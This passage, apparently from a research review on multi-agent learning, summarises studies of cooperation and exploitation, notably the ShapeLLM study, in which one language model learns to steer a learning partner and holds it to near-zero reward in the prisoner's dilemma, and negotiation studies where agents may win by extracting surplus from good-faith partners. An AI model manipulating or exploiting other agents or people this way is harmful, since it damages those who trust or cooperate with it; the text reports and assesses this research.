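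These failures matter when separately trained agents meet. Among the eight Trust-and-Split agents, both partners would be cooperative in 15 of the 28 possible pairings. In most of the others, a cooperative agent would meet a greedy one and have to defend itself.

The best evidence from tests with an independent benchmark's partners comes from Duque and colleagues' small networks. In a seven-player version of Melting Pot's Commons Harvest: Open, five copies of their agent shared an orchard with two greedy harvesters that they had not trained with. The agent averaged 1.63 on Melting Pot's scale, where 1 is meant to match the exploiter, and the next-best method scored 0.94. Duque and colleagues followed the Melting Pot contest's rules and reported the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The score also partly reflects how the five copies treated one another.

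### One language model steering another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studies how a language model can influence a partner that is still learning. Its method, ShapeLLM, trains one model, the shaper, against an ordinary learner. Both are copies of the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

Each training trial consists of five 20-round games. The ordinary learner updates after each game, and the only history in its prompt is the previous round. The shaper updates only at the end of a trial, to maximize its total reward over all five games. Its prompt also includes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial, which reflects changes in the partner's behavior. Unlike LOLA, the shaper doesn't require information about how the partner learns.

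The table gives average points per round after training. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, one player wins when the two choices match and the other wins when they differ.

| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
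| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

A lone defector gets 4 in this prisoner's dilemma, so the shaper was getting nearly the maximum. It first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The partner ended up with 0.10 a round when it could have secured 1 by always defecting. This is worse for the partner than extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, where giving in still leaves the partner with some gain. A partner that kept learning might discover that defecting scores higher, but the evaluation stopped both players' learning.

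An ordinary learner given extra information about past rounds gained no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information in the shaper's prompt doesn't explain its success. Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied how cooperative the partner was at the start, from about 25% to about 75%. The shaper again held the partner to between 0.01 and 0.07 points a round. The partners that cooperated most at the start ended up with the fewest points, which suggests that being cooperative at the start doesn't protect a partner from a shaper.

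The same method led to cooperation when cooperation benefited the shaper. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stags. In the last game, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 but left its partner's payoffs unchanged. The partner then learned to cooperate and earned almost three times as much as it would have from mutual defection.

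They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' rewards. In that case, the shaper cooperates at equilibrium while its partner defects, so the partner exploits the shaper.

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new ShapeLLM shaper for each kind of partner and then tested each pair together. The results show that one language model can steer another's learning when the two train together, but the study did not test whether a trained shaper could steer a partner it had not trained with. The models chose single-word moves and could not exchange messages.

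### Recent training with new partners

Several newer studies test trained language models with unfamiliar partners, mostly in zero-sum games. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents to adapt over a series of games. Against a strong search program in tic-tac-toe, the agents' share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100% by the last game of the series. This is good evidence of adaptation, but neither player in tic-tac-toe can gain by cooperating.

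Negotiation comes closer to a mixed-motive game. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters earned more than twice the reward of much larger models. It also did well against unfamiliar, stronger counterparts and against hostile characters. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) fine-tunes a smaller model on dialogues with GPT and Gemini opponents, using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The model outperformed a standard prompting method when it bargained with an unfamiliar DeepSeek seller.

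In the first of these studies, an agent succeeds by extracting more of the surplus, the total gain from a deal. Once both sides are going to agree, every extra dollar for the agent comes from its partner. The agent could therefore score well with a new partner through the same habits that made Piche and colleagues' greedy agents successful, and a high score doesn't show how it would treat a partner who makes concessions in good faith.

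Training with varied partners can also fix one weakness but leave another that keeps performance poor. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a learned negotiator that trained only in one-to-one negotiations, with no rivals present. When rival agents competed with it for scarce customers, it closed far fewer deals. A negotiator of the same design that trained among rivals avoided this drop but still did badly, because some of its inputs had different values in use than in training.
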